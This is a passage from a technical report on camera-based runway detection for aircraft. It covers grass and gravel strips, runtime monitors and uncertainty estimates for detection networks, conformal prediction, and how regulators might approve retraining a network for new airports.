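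A camera would solve only some of these users' problems. Nishnawbe Aski Nation reports that cloud in northern Ontario often sits at 300 to 500 feet, while existing procedures keep crews above minimums of 600 to 1,500 feet. People waiting for urgent medical flights have heard the aircraft above the cloud, unable to land. An ordinary camera can't see through that cloud. A satellite approach with vertical guidance could bring the aircraft below it, and a camera could then help over the last 1.7 to 2.9 kilometres of a three-degree descent.

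Such an approach requires a survey, markings and lights, so the same work would supply the coordinates a camera system needs. In 2023 NAV Canada, which runs the country's air navigation, began a five-year project to survey 82 northern airports and design procedures for them.

Some delays have other causes. One carrier told the Auditor General of Canada that in one territory it delayed or cancelled about 360 of 1,250 medical evacuations a year because it lacked reliable weather reports.

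### What the camera loses, and possible substitutes

| Clue at a paved runway | Usual condition at a grass or gravel field | Possible substitute | Weakness of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edges | Grass grows in and gravel spreads | Mown boundary or rows of edge markers | The boundary can move with each mowing; a one-metre marker is under a pixel wide beyond 890 m |
| Threshold stripes | None | Boards across the end, or surveyed coordinates | Boards are small; many strips have no recent survey |
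| Contrast with the ground | Weak and seasonal | Texture, such as wheel tracks and mowing lines | Hayfields and farm tracks have similar texture |
| Standard width | Varies, sometimes along one strip | Surveyed width | Out of date once somebody mows differently |
| Terminal, taxiways and lights | Few or none | Wind sock | A three-metre sock is about one pixel long at 2.7 km and can stand anywhere on the field |

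The pixel figures assume the LARD 2.0 camera. A grass runway can have very little contrast with its surroundings. If mown grass reflects 10% of the light and uncut grass 8%, the contrast by the earlier formula is 0.11, about half that of worn asphalt beside green grass. Gravel that reflects 25% stands out against conifer forest, with a contrast of 0.72. In winter the same runway may be packed snow between banks of fresh snow. If these reflect 75% and 85%, the contrast is only −0.06.

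Edge markers are probably the best visual substitute, because they stay in place and fitting a line through ten of them averages out some of the error in locating each one. Surveyed coordinates are even more useful because they stay valid in every season.

Good records are less common for these fields, though. A pilot writes in Flying that an airport directory gives the exact width, length, slope and markings of a concrete strip, and warns that hidden risks cause the most trouble on unpaved ones. Official dimensions can also change while the ground stays the same. Nishnawbe Aski Nation wants the authorities to declare the cleared areas and overrun strips at Ontario's remote airports as runway, which would add about 500 feet to the official runway length at each airport.

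### Why ragged edges spoil the calculated position

A camera system finds its distance by comparing the runway's width in pixels with a stored width *W*. Suppose each edge strays by about *s* metres from its recorded line, and the network places each edge with an error of about *p* pixels. If these errors are independent, the typical relative error in distance *d* is

$$\frac{\sigma_d}{d} \approx \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\left(\frac{s}{W}\right)^2+\left(\frac{p\,d}{fW}\right)^2}$$

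where *f* is the camera constant. The second term shrinks as the aircraft approaches, but the first, like any error in a stored width, does not. The table assumes a pixel error of 0.5 and, for the ragged strip, edges that stray by 1.5 metres. An 18-metre width is about Oregon's minimum.

| Distance from the threshold | Paved, 45 m wide | Paved, 18 m wide | Ragged grass, 18 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
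| 3 km | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| 1 km | 1.8% | 4.4% | 13% |
| 500 m | 0.9% | 2.2% | 12% |

The calculated height has the same percentage error. Fitting a line along the whole edge would average out small irregularities, but it would not remove the error from a strip mown a metre too wide on each side.

The method also assumes that the two edges are parallel. If a strip 762 metres (2,500 feet) long is 18 metres wide at the near end and 19 metres at the far end, its edges appear to meet about six pixels above the true vanishing point when seen from 1.5 kilometres out on a three-degree path. A system that uses that point to measure the glide path would report about 3.4 degrees, and a pilot who corrected for it would descend too low. An upward slope of 0.6% looks the same, so an attitude sensor can't distinguish the widening from a slope unless somebody has surveyed the slope.

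The shape check described earlier tests whether four corners could belong to a rectangle of known proportions. A ragged strip may fail this check even when it is detected correctly, and loosening the limit lets more real errors through.

Uneven edges affect sideways guidance much less than distance estimates, because independent errors in the two edges partly cancel. If each edge strays by 1.5 metres, the midpoint is typically wrong by about 1.1 metres. A camera with a poor distance estimate could therefore still line an aircraft up with a grass strip, if satellite navigation, an altimeter and a surveyed threshold supply the distance and height.

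### Finding a strip, or any safe place to land

Recognising an informal airstrip is a different task from choosing an emergency landing site. Mistaking a smooth hayfield for an airstrip is a recognition error, even though the field may be a good place for an emergency landing. Most of the relevant research is about choosing emergency landing sites.

In *Free LSD* (2018), Hinzmann, Stastny and colleagues present a landing system for small fixed-wing drones that needs no prior knowledge of the area. It identifies candidate sites by texture and shape, then checks ground roughness and slope, obstacles under the approach, and wind. It calculates an approach path from the aircraft's flight dynamics, an elevation map built on board, and the expected errors in position and control. The team tested it on realistic synthetic images and in real surroundings. Some of the target aircraft have no landing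 gear, so a site that suits them may not suit a wheeled aircraft such as a Cessna.

*Development of an Uneven Terrain Decision-Aid Landing System for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* addresses piloted light aircraft in an emergency. Its design uses stereo vision, which compares pictures from two cameras to measure distance. The error grows with the square of the distance:

$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2\,p}{f\,B}$$

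Here *B* is the spacing between the cameras and *p* is the error in matching the two pictures. With cameras two metres apart, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel and the LARD 2.0 camera constant, the distance error is about 5.6 metres at 200 metres and 1.4 metres at 100. On a six-degree glide, these produce ground height errors of roughly 60 and 15 centimetres. A ditch would therefore show up clearly only in the last 100 metres or so, about three seconds before a light aircraft reaches it. A pilot could inspect the field on a low pass first, but only with a working engine.

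Some hazards don't appear in a picture. In *Researches on airplane performance on a grass airfield*, Pytka, Tomiło and colleagues (2023) measured take-off and landing distances on grass, accounting for soil strength, moisture and vegetation. A camera can capture the vegetation, but soft soil under it may look just like firm soil.

Public scores for detecting grass or gravel airstrips are hard to find, as are datasets for measuring them. Bougacha and colleagues note that earlier studies of vision-based landing mostly used proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely described their operational design domain (ODD) in detail, so readers often can't tell whether the studies included unpaved strips.

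One person could label a first test set in about 37 hours. Canada's 110 unpaved remote airports have at least 220 landing directions, and the estimate assumes 30 pictures of each, at the 20 seconds per picture that Daedalean's labelling took. A second person should label some of the same pictures, because the distance between the two outlines would show how precisely people can locate a strip's edges. The set would also need many look-alikes, such as farm tracks and hayfields. If an aircraft passes 100 of these for every real strip, and a detector marks 2% of them and 90% of the strips, about 69% of its marks will be wrong. Checking each mark against a list of known airfields would remove most of these errors, but it would also remove any real strip missing from the list.

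### What current products accept as a runway

The average Ontario gravel runway is too short for Garmin's Autoland, which also requires a hard surface. Even with the proposed extension, it would be about 500 feet below the 4,500-foot minimum for the Piper M600.

Learned products for light aircraft do not yet recognise runways of any kind. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported in October 2025 that Daedalean's first product in certification, which detects other air traffic, had passed two of four audits. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the company's runway prototype was not intended to perform well on unpowered approaches. This rules out landings after an engine failure, one of the most likely reasons for a pilot to need an unfamiliar strip. The angle of descent may not be the obstacle, since a light aircraft that glides nine metres forward for each metre of height lost descends at about 6.3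 degrees, within the prototype's limit of eight.

### Whether to exclude these fields

The argument for exclusion is that nobody can put a reliable limit on the errors. A limit on the calculated position depends on known corners and a correct width, and mowing a grass strip can change both in an afternoon. For automatic landing this argument seems decisive, at least until a field has a survey, fixed markers and somebody responsible for keeping its edges as recorded. Nishnawbe Aski Nation wants governments to pave and extend Ontario's remote runways, which would bring them closer to existing limits, but northern operators told the Auditor General that pavement is expensive to install and maintain.

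Supporters of wider use reply that pilots of small aircraft gain most from help at such fields, above all in an emergency, and that advice to a pilot needs a weaker guarantee than automatic control. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a good suggestion raises the chance of a survivable landing by *u* and a bad one lowers it by *v*. The advice helps on average if the share of good suggestions, *r*, satisfies

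$$r > \frac{v}{u+v}$$

If the engine has failed, a good suggestion might add 10 percentage points and a bad one might subtract 30, so the advice is worth having when more than 75% of suggestions are good. An applicant could support that figure at 95% confidence with 11 randomly chosen test cases and no failures. On a routine flight, the pilot can go elsewhere, so a good suggestion may add much less. If it adds only 0.01 points, the required share rises to 99.97%, which would take about 9,000 test cases without a failure to support.

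The gains and losses here are invented, but simulator trials with and without the system could measure them. The advice doesn't help a pilot who would have picked a good field anyway.

The harder problem is that pilots given the advice for emergencies may start to rely on it for routine landings, where the same error rate is unacceptable. A display could discourage this by showing an unpaved strip's outline and direction, but not a glide path calculated from its width.

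## Recognizing an unfamiliar airport during the approach

Software can easily check whether an airport was in a network's training data by looking up the aircraft's position in a list of training airports. That check isn't much use on its own, because a crew needs to know whether the network is likely to be wrong on the current approach. The Florida prototype gave good guidance on all three approaches to Vero Beach's runway 12R, which was new to it, but its network made large errors at Brno, an airport in its training data.

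A written ODD can't settle whether a picture is familiar, because an unfamiliar picture can still fall inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that training can also leave a gap where there were plenty of pictures. This is quite possibly what happened at Brno.

A runtime monitor is a separate check that can reject the network's output in flight. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three types, which check the operating conditions, the image, or the network's internal signals and output, and they built one of each for a runway detector. An image must pass the checks on position and on the image itself before it reaches the network.

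### Checking the aircraft's position

The position check uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors to confirm that the aircraft is on a normal approach. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Two kilometres from the point where the 4-degree angle is measured, this allows the aircraft to be up to 140 metres to the side. Its roll and heading may be up to 10 degrees off, and its nose may point up to 8 degrees below the horizon.

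Engineers can verify such fixed rules with ordinary methods. But the cone has the same shape at every airport, so the check does not detect unfamiliar airports. The ODD also required clear daylight, runway markings and an unobstructed view. Dario and colleagues left these conditions out of the check because the dataset records little about each picture beyond the aircraft's position, its attitude and the time of day.

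### Checking the picture

The image check measures four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), the amount of sharp edges, and entropy, which describes how varied the pixels are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of pixels at grey level *k*. A uniformly grey picture has an entropy of 0, and one that uses 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to each property across the training pictures and marked off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a picture if any of the four values falls in those extremes.

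The check works well on some damaged pictures. Adding mild random noise to the test set raised the share of pictures with errors from 20% to 32%, and the check rejected nearly every picture. It did much worse on a blur like frosted glass. At medium strength, the blur raised the share of pictures with errors to 39%, but the check rejected only 19% of the pictures, about the same share as before.

The check could just as easily miss an unfamiliar airport on a clear day. Its four measurements stay the same when an image is turned upside down, so it would accept an upside-down runway. It might flag a desert because sand is pale, but a canal beside the runway or a missing row of threshold stripes would barely change the measurements.

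There is weak evidence that the check responds to new places. If it cuts off 1% at each end of each curve, it should reject at most about 8% of pictures like those in training. It rejected 19% of the undamaged test pictures, all of which showed new runways. The new landscapes may explain part of the difference, but so could a poorly fitting curve or the test pictures taken from outside the approach cone. Whatever the cause, the detector was wrong on 21% of the pictures the check rejected, hardly more than its average error rate.

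### Checking the network's internal signals

The box test uses the numbers in the network's last layer before its output. Dario and colleagues collected these numbers for every correct detection in the training pictures and sorted them into groups. For each group, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every number. These limits define a box with one dimension for each number. In flight, the monitor accepts a detection if its numbers fall inside one of the boxes.

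Suppose one group's values range from 3 to 5 for the first number and from 1 to 2 for the second. A detection with the values 4 and 1.5 passes, while one with 4 and 6 fails unless another box contains it.

The box test can miss a wrong detection if its numbers look familiar. With the heaviest noise, the detector made errors on 82% of pictures, and the test caught only about one in 17 of them. The test also requires a detection, so it probably can't help when the network misses the runway altogether.

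Valentin and colleagues propose a different internal check in their work on interpretability. It looks for the network components that respond to things like threshold markings and pavement edges, and calculates the probability that the network has found enough of them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here *a*ⱼ is 1 if component *j* is active and 0 if it isn't. Because *b* can't be positive and the weights *β*ⱼ can't be negative, the monitor tends towards rejection when no components are active, and each active component can only raise the probability. This is a sensible design for unfamiliar airports, where missing evidence should count against the network.

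In their test, 34 of the 512 components were enough to separate cutouts with a runway from cutouts without one. A randomly chosen runway cutout scored higher than a randomly chosen empty one 96% of the time. But telling a runway from a field is much easier than telling whether the network has placed the corners of an unfamiliar runway correctly. The researchers also derived the components from the same test pictures, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

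### How much the monitors helped

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 undamaged synthetic pictures. They counted a picture as an error if the detector missed the runway or placed a box wrongly. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
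|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box test | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and box test | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut accepted errors from 20.2% of all pictures to 10.5%, but they rejected 40.8% of the pictures to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut accepted errors to 12.0%. Among accepted pictures, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The box test was the most selective, since 38% of the pictures it rejected contained errors, compared with about 22% for each of the other two monitors.

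Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use. They chose simple methods to illustrate each kind of monitor, so better methods may exist.

The experiment also can't show whether the monitors recognise unfamiliar airports, because all 79 test runways were new to the detector and there were no familiar ones for comparison. A monitor that perfectly recognised unfamiliar runways would have rejected all 2,212 pictures, including the four-fifths that the network got right.

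Comparing training airports with held-out ones would measure how much accuracy a detector loses, and the same comparison could test the monitors. A good monitor would reject most pictures from the few airports where the detector does badly, and few from other airports. Dario and colleagues have published their code, so the work would mostly be generating pictures.

### Four networks that may disagree

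Balduzzi and colleagues built their runway extractor from four copies of one network, trained in the same way from different random starting values, and used disagreement between the copies as a warning. The copies should give similar answers where the training pictures leave little room for doubt, but they may disagree on an unusual picture.

Each copy *M* estimates a value *γ̂*ₘ and predicts its own variance *V*ₘ. For a single output, such as the distance in pixels to the threshold, the combined variance is

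$$V = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{M} V_M + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{M}\big(\hat\gamma_M - \hat\gamma\big)^2$$

where *γ̂* is the average of the four estimates. The first term is the uncertainty that the copies predict, and the second is their disagreement. The extractor has six outputs, so *V* becomes a six-by-six table that also shows how errors in different outputs go together. The score for a picture *x* is

$$\text{OODscore}(x) = \left\lVert \left(\frac{V_{ij}(x)}{\bar\sigma_i\,\bar\sigma_j}\right)_{1\le i,j\le 6} \right\rVert$$

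where *σ̄*ᵢ is the typical uncertainty of output *i* in training, and the double bars reduce the table to one number.

For example, suppose the four copies predict the threshold at 48, 50, 50 and 52 pixels, each with a variance of 4. The combined variance is 6. If the typical uncertainty in training is 2.5 pixels, this output contributes 6/2.5², or about 1. If the copies instead predict 40, 50, 60 and 70, the variance is 129 and the contribution is about 21. But if all four copies predict 70 when the correct value is 50, the contribution is 0.64, lower than in the first case.

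The last case is a real danger because the four copies share a design and a training set, so all four may have learned to rely on the same landmark. Balduzzi and colleagues say a full assessment would have to show that the copies fail in different ways.

They tested the score on ordinary validation cutouts and on cutouts the detector had wrongly marked as runways in flight. At the chosen cutoff, they report a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. Judging by how both figures change with the cutoff, this means the monitor accepted 96.4% of the real runways, and 98.6% of the cutouts it accepted were real. With a looser cutoff, it accepted 99.1% of the real runways, but 87.6% of the cutouts it accepted were real.

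The score is therefore good at rejecting things that aren't runways. The validation results reveal very little about how well it flags unfamiliar airports, because the validation set counted runways excluded from training as normal, so a monitor that flagged them would have scored worse. This monitor rejected only 3.6% of the validation cutouts. If a fifth of the cutouts showed excluded runways, it accepted at least 82% of those, even though the network's errors on them were about ten times as large.

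The four copies together overestimated their uncertainty on training pictures but underestimated it on runways excluded from training, so a crew would get too little warning on unfamiliar runways, where they would need it most.

This monitor was off during the Florida flights, so the prototype withheld guidance on runway 12L probably because of the uncertainty of the filtered pose, which it tracked separately.

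### A guarantee that a new airport breaks

Another approach, conformal prediction, enlarges the detector's box until it is very likely to contain the whole runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* because the next stage receives only a cutout of the image. The pose estimate becomes unreliable if the cutout loses too many of the runway's corners, but if the cutout is too large, the network has to locate the corners in a coarser picture.

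An engineer first runs the finished detector on a separate set of labelled calibration pictures. For each side of the box, the engineer measures how far the true edge lay beyond the predicted one, either in pixels or as a fraction of the box's size. To contain the whole runway with probability 1 − *α*, each side may fail with probability *α*/4. With *n* calibration pictures, the margin for a side is then the measurement at position

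$$k = \left\lceil (n+1)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{4}\right)\right\rceil$$

in order from smallest to largest. With 999 pictures and a target of 90%, this is the 975th. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors and no change to the network.

The method assumes that the calibration pictures and the new picture are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. Pictures from a new airport break this assumption if the detector makes larger errors there. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, are independent on the four sides, and are three times as large at the new airport. A margin that had kept the whole runway inside the box 90% of the time would do so only about 30% of the time there. The crew would get no warning, because the margin is set from the calibration pictures and doesn't widen at an unfamiliar airport.

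Calibrating by airport would restore a weaker guarantee. An engineer would record the largest margin required by any picture of each held-out airport, then use the largest of these margins everywhere. If the new airport is drawn at random from the same population, the probability that this margin is enough for a similar set of its pictures is at least *A*/(*A* + 1), where *A* is the number of calibration airports. With 130 airports, this is 99.2%. However, the single worst picture would set the margin, which might make the cutout too coarse to be useful. The guarantee also would not apply to a remote strip, which is not a random draw from a list of busy airports.

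### What a rejection costs

If a pilot can see the runway in daylight, a rejection does little harm. Balduzzi and colleagues rate an announced loss of guidance as minor because the pilot lands by eye. They give the same rating for a fully autonomous aircraft, provided that it has another way to land. If the aircraft's other systems don't detect the loss, the rating rises to hazardous.

In a July 2026 analysis for the FAA, Paul and colleagues at GE examined a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each supply a separate network. A filter removes unusual pictures before they reach the networks, and a network produces no output when its picture is removed. They rate the loss of steering data from all three networks as catastrophic, the same rating they give to misleading data.

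Three cameras protect the aircraft if one breaks, but they offer much less protection at an unfamiliar airport, where all three record the same runway in the same light and the filters may well reject all their pictures at once. The data come from one simulated runway, so how often this would happen is unknown. Paul and colleagues also leave open how to define an unusual picture for the filter and how to detect a network's failures in flight.

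A simple rule shows how the best setting for a monitor depends on the alternatives. Suppose that silence does harm *c*ₛ, wrong guidance does harm *c*_w and correct guidance does none. Rejecting a picture is better when the probability *p* of an error satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_s}{c_w}$$

If giving no guidance is a thousandth as harmful as giving wrong guidance, the monitor should reject any guidance with more than a 0.1% chance of error. If it is half as harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. The same monitor would therefore need a much stricter setting on the approach than on the ground.

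It is useful to check during the approach whether the network can handle the airport, because the crew can still go around. A monitor could combine many pictures instead of judging each one alone. Suppose it normally rejects 10% of pictures, but 40% at an airport where the network struggles. If it raised an alarm after eight rejections in 30 independent pictures, it would catch 96% of approaches to airports where the network struggles, with false alarms on 0.8% of other approaches. At six pictures a second, 30 pictures take five seconds, but neighbouring frames are so alike that the monitor would need much longer to gather that much independent evidence.

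An airliner at 140 knots takes about 80 seconds to get from six kilometres to 280 metres away, which leaves some time to recognize the airport. But the early pictures are among the hardest to judge. Balduzzi and colleagues show examples of real runways that their monitor wrongly rejected, and all of them were very distant, very close or hard to see.

If the monitor rejects an airport because of its landscape or markings, going around may not help, because the monitor will probably reject it again on the next approach. The crew then has to land by eye, use other equipment or divert, and at a remote strip in poor weather they may have only one of those options, or none. An operator could identify many of these cases before departure by running the monitor on rendered or recorded approaches to the destination, and could carry enough fuel to divert if the monitor rejects too many of those approaches.

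## Extending an approved model to new airports

Suppose a regulator has approved a landing system at 100 named airports, and an airline asks to add ten. The applicant can test the existing network at the new airports, change only the airport database or the operational design domain (ODD), or retrain the network with pictures of the new airports. Retraining is the hardest to approve because it can make the system worse at the original 100.

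### What each method changes

| Method | What changes in the approved design | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test the unchanged network | Only the list of approved airports | Test approaches at each new airport |
| Add database entries | Stored runway data | Survey records, proof that the old entries are unchanged, and approaches on which the camera and the new entries agree |
| Widen the ODD | Written limits and any software that enforces them | Tests at a sample of the airports that only the wider limits admit |
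| Retrain the network | Potentially every weight (adjustable number) in the network | Tests at the new airports and repeat tests at all the old ones |

If the regulator approved the system by written description, an airport that already fits the ODD needs no further approval. Widening the ODD takes more evidence than adding a few airports by name. Suppose the ten new runways are all 23 metres wide and the ODD requires at least 30 metres. Even if the network passes at all ten, up to 26% of other 23-metre runways could be unsuitable, by the calculation used earlier for clean approaches. That result would support adding the ten airports by name, but not lowering the minimum width to 23 metres.

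EASA's 2024 concept paper calls the first method a "change of installation", and one of its examples is a function approved for one airport that needs approval for another. The applicant first assesses whether the old and new ODDs are compatible and whether the model performs well enough for the new use, then goes through the paper's objectives again, reusing earlier evidence where nothing has changed. The counts below come from EASA's comparison of four kinds of change.

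| Change | Objectives for which earlier evidence can be reused, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| New onboard computer | 30 |
| New version of the training software | 17 |
| New airport | 12 |
| New function | 0 |

The counts are only a rough guide because some objectives take far more work than others. Still, an applicant can reuse less evidence for a new airport than for a new computer, because a new airport requires new data and new proof that the model generalizes. EASA expects a new airport to shift the boundaries of the ODD without adding parameters. That may be optimistic, since an unfamiliar airport can differ in a feature that nobody thought to record.

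### How retraining causes forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on pictures that a network handled well before further training. If *e*ₐ is the average error at airport *a*, *w* the old weights and *w*′ the new ones, the amount of forgetting at that airport is

$$F_a = e_a(w') - e_a(w)$$

A positive value means that the network has become worse there. A single training step shows how this happens. Training on the new airports moves the weights a small distance *η* in the direction that reduces the error there fastest. If *g*_new and *g*ₐ are the gradients, which describe how the errors at the new airports and at airport *a* respond to each weight, then

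$$w' = w - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}, \qquad F_a \approx -\eta\; g_a \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the same adjustments help both sets of airports, the product of the gradients is positive and the error at airport *a* falls too. If the adjustments conflict, the product is negative and the error rises. For example, training on pictures of dark runways on pale sand might weaken a network's reliance on bright pavement, a cue that had worked well at forest airports.

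Engineers can reduce forgetting by including pictures of the old airports in the new training set, but training usually minimises the average error, which can fall even when the error at some old airports rises. Suppose the error is 2 pixels at each of 100 old airports and 8 pixels at each of ten new ones. Retraining cuts the error to 2.5 pixels at the new airports but raises it to 5 pixels at five of the old ones, leaving the other 95 unchanged. The average over all 110 airports still falls from 2.5 to 2.2 pixels.

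Another option is to freeze part of the network. EASA notes that the early layers of an image network detect general features such as edges and colours, so engineers often keep these layers fixed and retrain only the last ones. Fewer weights change, but every image still passes through the retrained layers, so results can change at any airport.

Retraining the network from random weights doesn't avoid the problem. Networks that start from different random weights can give different answers for the same picture, as the four copies in Daedalean's runway extractor can. The retrained network may therefore fail on different pictures than the original did, even if the engineers add no training pictures.

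### Retesting the 100 airports

A regression test checks whether a change has damaged something that used to work. Engineers would run the old and new networks on the same recorded approaches to every approved airport and compare the results airport by airport. Because both networks process identical pictures, weather and light can't explain a change in error. The applicant should set the largest acceptable drop in performance before seeing the results, with a separate and much stricter limit for wrong guidance.

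Testing the unchanged network first makes sense. Suppose it passes at seven of the ten new airports. The regulator can add those seven and leave the rest of the approval as it is. If the applicant then retrains the network to pass at the other three, it needs testing at all 110 airports, including the seven where it has just passed.

The table assumes one landing direction per airport, 25 approaches per test and nine minutes of flying per approach, which was Daedalean's pace in Florida.

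| Step | Approaches | New flying |
|---|---|---|
| Test the unchanged network at ten new airports | 250 | 37.5 hours |
| Retest the retrained network at 107 airports with saved recordings | 2,675 | None |
| Test it at the three difficult airports with new recordings | 75 | 11 hours |
| Replace the recordings for 20 of the old airports | 500 | 75 hours |

The three difficult airports need new recordings because the engineers will probably use the first ones for training. At the other 107 airports, saved recordings are suitable only if they come from the same kind of camera and the engineers have never used them for training. Replaying a recording can't test how the network's errors would affect the aircraft's path in service, because the recorded path is fixed. The applicant would therefore also need some simulated or real flights with the new network guiding the aircraft.

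With 25 approaches per airport, the test should reveal frequent failures but will probably miss rare ones. If retraining causes the model to fail on one approach in ten at an airport, the recordings from that airport have a 93% chance of including at least one failure. If it causes failures on one in a hundred, the chance is 22%.

Checking so many airports also produces false alarms. If the test wrongly flags an airport where performance has not worsened 5% of the time, it will flag about five of the 100 old airports after a harmless change. The applicant could record new approaches at the flagged airports and repeat the comparison there, using the same limit on acceptable loss.

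Like a held-out airport, a set of recordings becomes a less independent test each time engineers study its failures and adjust the network. Luck adds to the problem. Suppose an unsuitable network has a 5% chance of passing. If engineers try ten such networks, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The real chance would be lower because successive versions tend to fail on the same pictures. An applicant can limit the problem by recording every use of the test set, withholding some airports' results from the engineers, and replacing part of the set for each release. The last row of the table allows for replacing a fifth of the original airports' recordings for each release, so that all of them would be replaced after five releases.

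### Major changes, minor changes and software

American and European rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Other changes are major and need more scrutiny. A new cabin light fitting might be minor, but a retrained runway network that supplies landing guidance would be hard to call minor, because its new errors could affect reliability at any airport.

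Adding new airport data usually takes much less paperwork. Suppliers regularly update navigation databases without asking the regulator to approve a new aircraft design each time. Adding runways to a landing system's database could work the same way if the original approval covers any runway with suitable data. If the approval lists specific airports, adding an airport also means amending that list.

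The main standard for conventional software is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). When engineers modify approved software, they analyse which requirements, code and data the change affects, trace how information and control pass between parts of the program, and verify the affected parts again. For example, if they correct the formula that converts pixels to metres, they may be able to show that the radio software is unaffected.

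This method doesn't work well inside a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret individual weights, so engineers can't easily trace a requirement to the weights that meet it. They add that a single test image can exercise the whole network, so the usual measure of code coverage reaches 100% almost at once. An engineer can still show that retraining left the database and the pose formula unchanged, but the analysis can't identify a part of the network that is safe to leave untested.

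### What the rules say in December 2026

No aviation regulator seems to have published final rules on retraining an approved network. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is still the most advanced attempt at binding rules. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

The 2024 concept paper is more specific, but retraining for new airports does not clearly fit either of two relevant categories. The first, "change of installation", appears to cover only unchanged networks, because the paper's guidance on reusing earlier models says that modifying them "is not warranted". The second, transfer learning, covers retraining an existing model for a new or adapted task. All 15 learning objectives and all 11 implementation objectives in EASA's list apply to transfer learning, though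 the applicant can reuse some of the work on explaining the original model. A runway network retrained on ten more airports still performs the same task, so an applicant would need to agree with EASA on which category applies.

Whatever the category, EASA expects the applicant to keep the training, validation and test data for each approved version, along with the tools used to process them. Without these records, nobody could rebuild the old network or find out why the new one differs.

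The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers only models that stay fixed in service. In a presentation, its committee at SAE International and EUROCAE describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". On that view, each retrained network needs its own qualification. The committee allows a qualified model to have open problem reports (records of known faults), so a weakness at one airport need not force an immediate update. The working group's EUROCAE page lists a target date of June 2027 for a report with supporting information for the standard.

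The US FAA's roadmap for AI safety calls for separate methods for "learned" systems, which stay fixed, and "learning" systems, which change in use. AIA, the American aerospace trade association, argues that current certification largely suits learned systems. A network that engineers retrain and then freeze every few months is a learned system on any given flight, but over several years its behaviour can change as much as a learning system's.

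The FAA handles early applications one at a time through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a low-risk function so that it and the FAA could focus on what evidence a neural network needs. A retrained landing system would probably need a similar agreement. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, so general guidance did not seem imminent.

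The FAA is also reconsidering which certification requirements should apply to changed aircraft of all kinds. In April 2024, it set up a committee to examine whether it needs new rules on this, and that committee produced the *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026).

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. According to TrustAI Consulting, the plan must describe the kinds of change a model may undergo, how the manufacturer will test and monitor them, and what safeguards will limit the risk. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

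A similar plan for a runway network might allow new training pictures from airports within the existing ODD but no change to the network's design. It would specify the regression test and the largest acceptable loss of performance at any airport. An update that failed the test or made changes the plan didn't cover would need a normal application.

Aviation already has a comparable arrangement, in which the regulator relies on a company's procedures instead of examining every change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) says that companies with an approved design organisation should be able to certify certain major changes themselves. But the regulator has years of experience with conventional designs and very little with retrained networks.

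The comparison with medical devices fails mainly because less evidence is available for landing systems. A device that helps a doctor read scans may process thousands of cases a month, and the doctor can check its output against other tests. If a landing system gives wrong guidance close to the ground, the crew has only seconds to react, and the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any practical regression test to confirm. An airline could also install the same faulty update across its whole fleet within days.

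The British government's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* warns that an update to a medical product may alter clinical results in ways that are not immediately apparent, because the product's intended purpose stays the same. Retraining a runway network could also have hidden effects if its purpose and operational design domain (ODD) stay the same.

A plan approved in advance would suit an unchanged network better than a retrained one. The regulator could approve a procedure for testing the network at each new airport, and the applicant could add the airports where it passes without the risk that retraining would worsen its performance at the others. If regulators want to try a plan that allows retraining, an advisory display is a safer place to start than automatic landing.

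### How often to update

Daedalean takes a cautious approach to updating its traffic detector, PilotEye. It trains the networks in the laboratory and keeps them fixed in flight, so the same input always produces the same output. It tests and validates updates before technicians install them during ground maintenance, AOPA reported in October 2025. No safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation at that time, and there still appear to be no public terms for updating the network in any certified product that uses learned perception.

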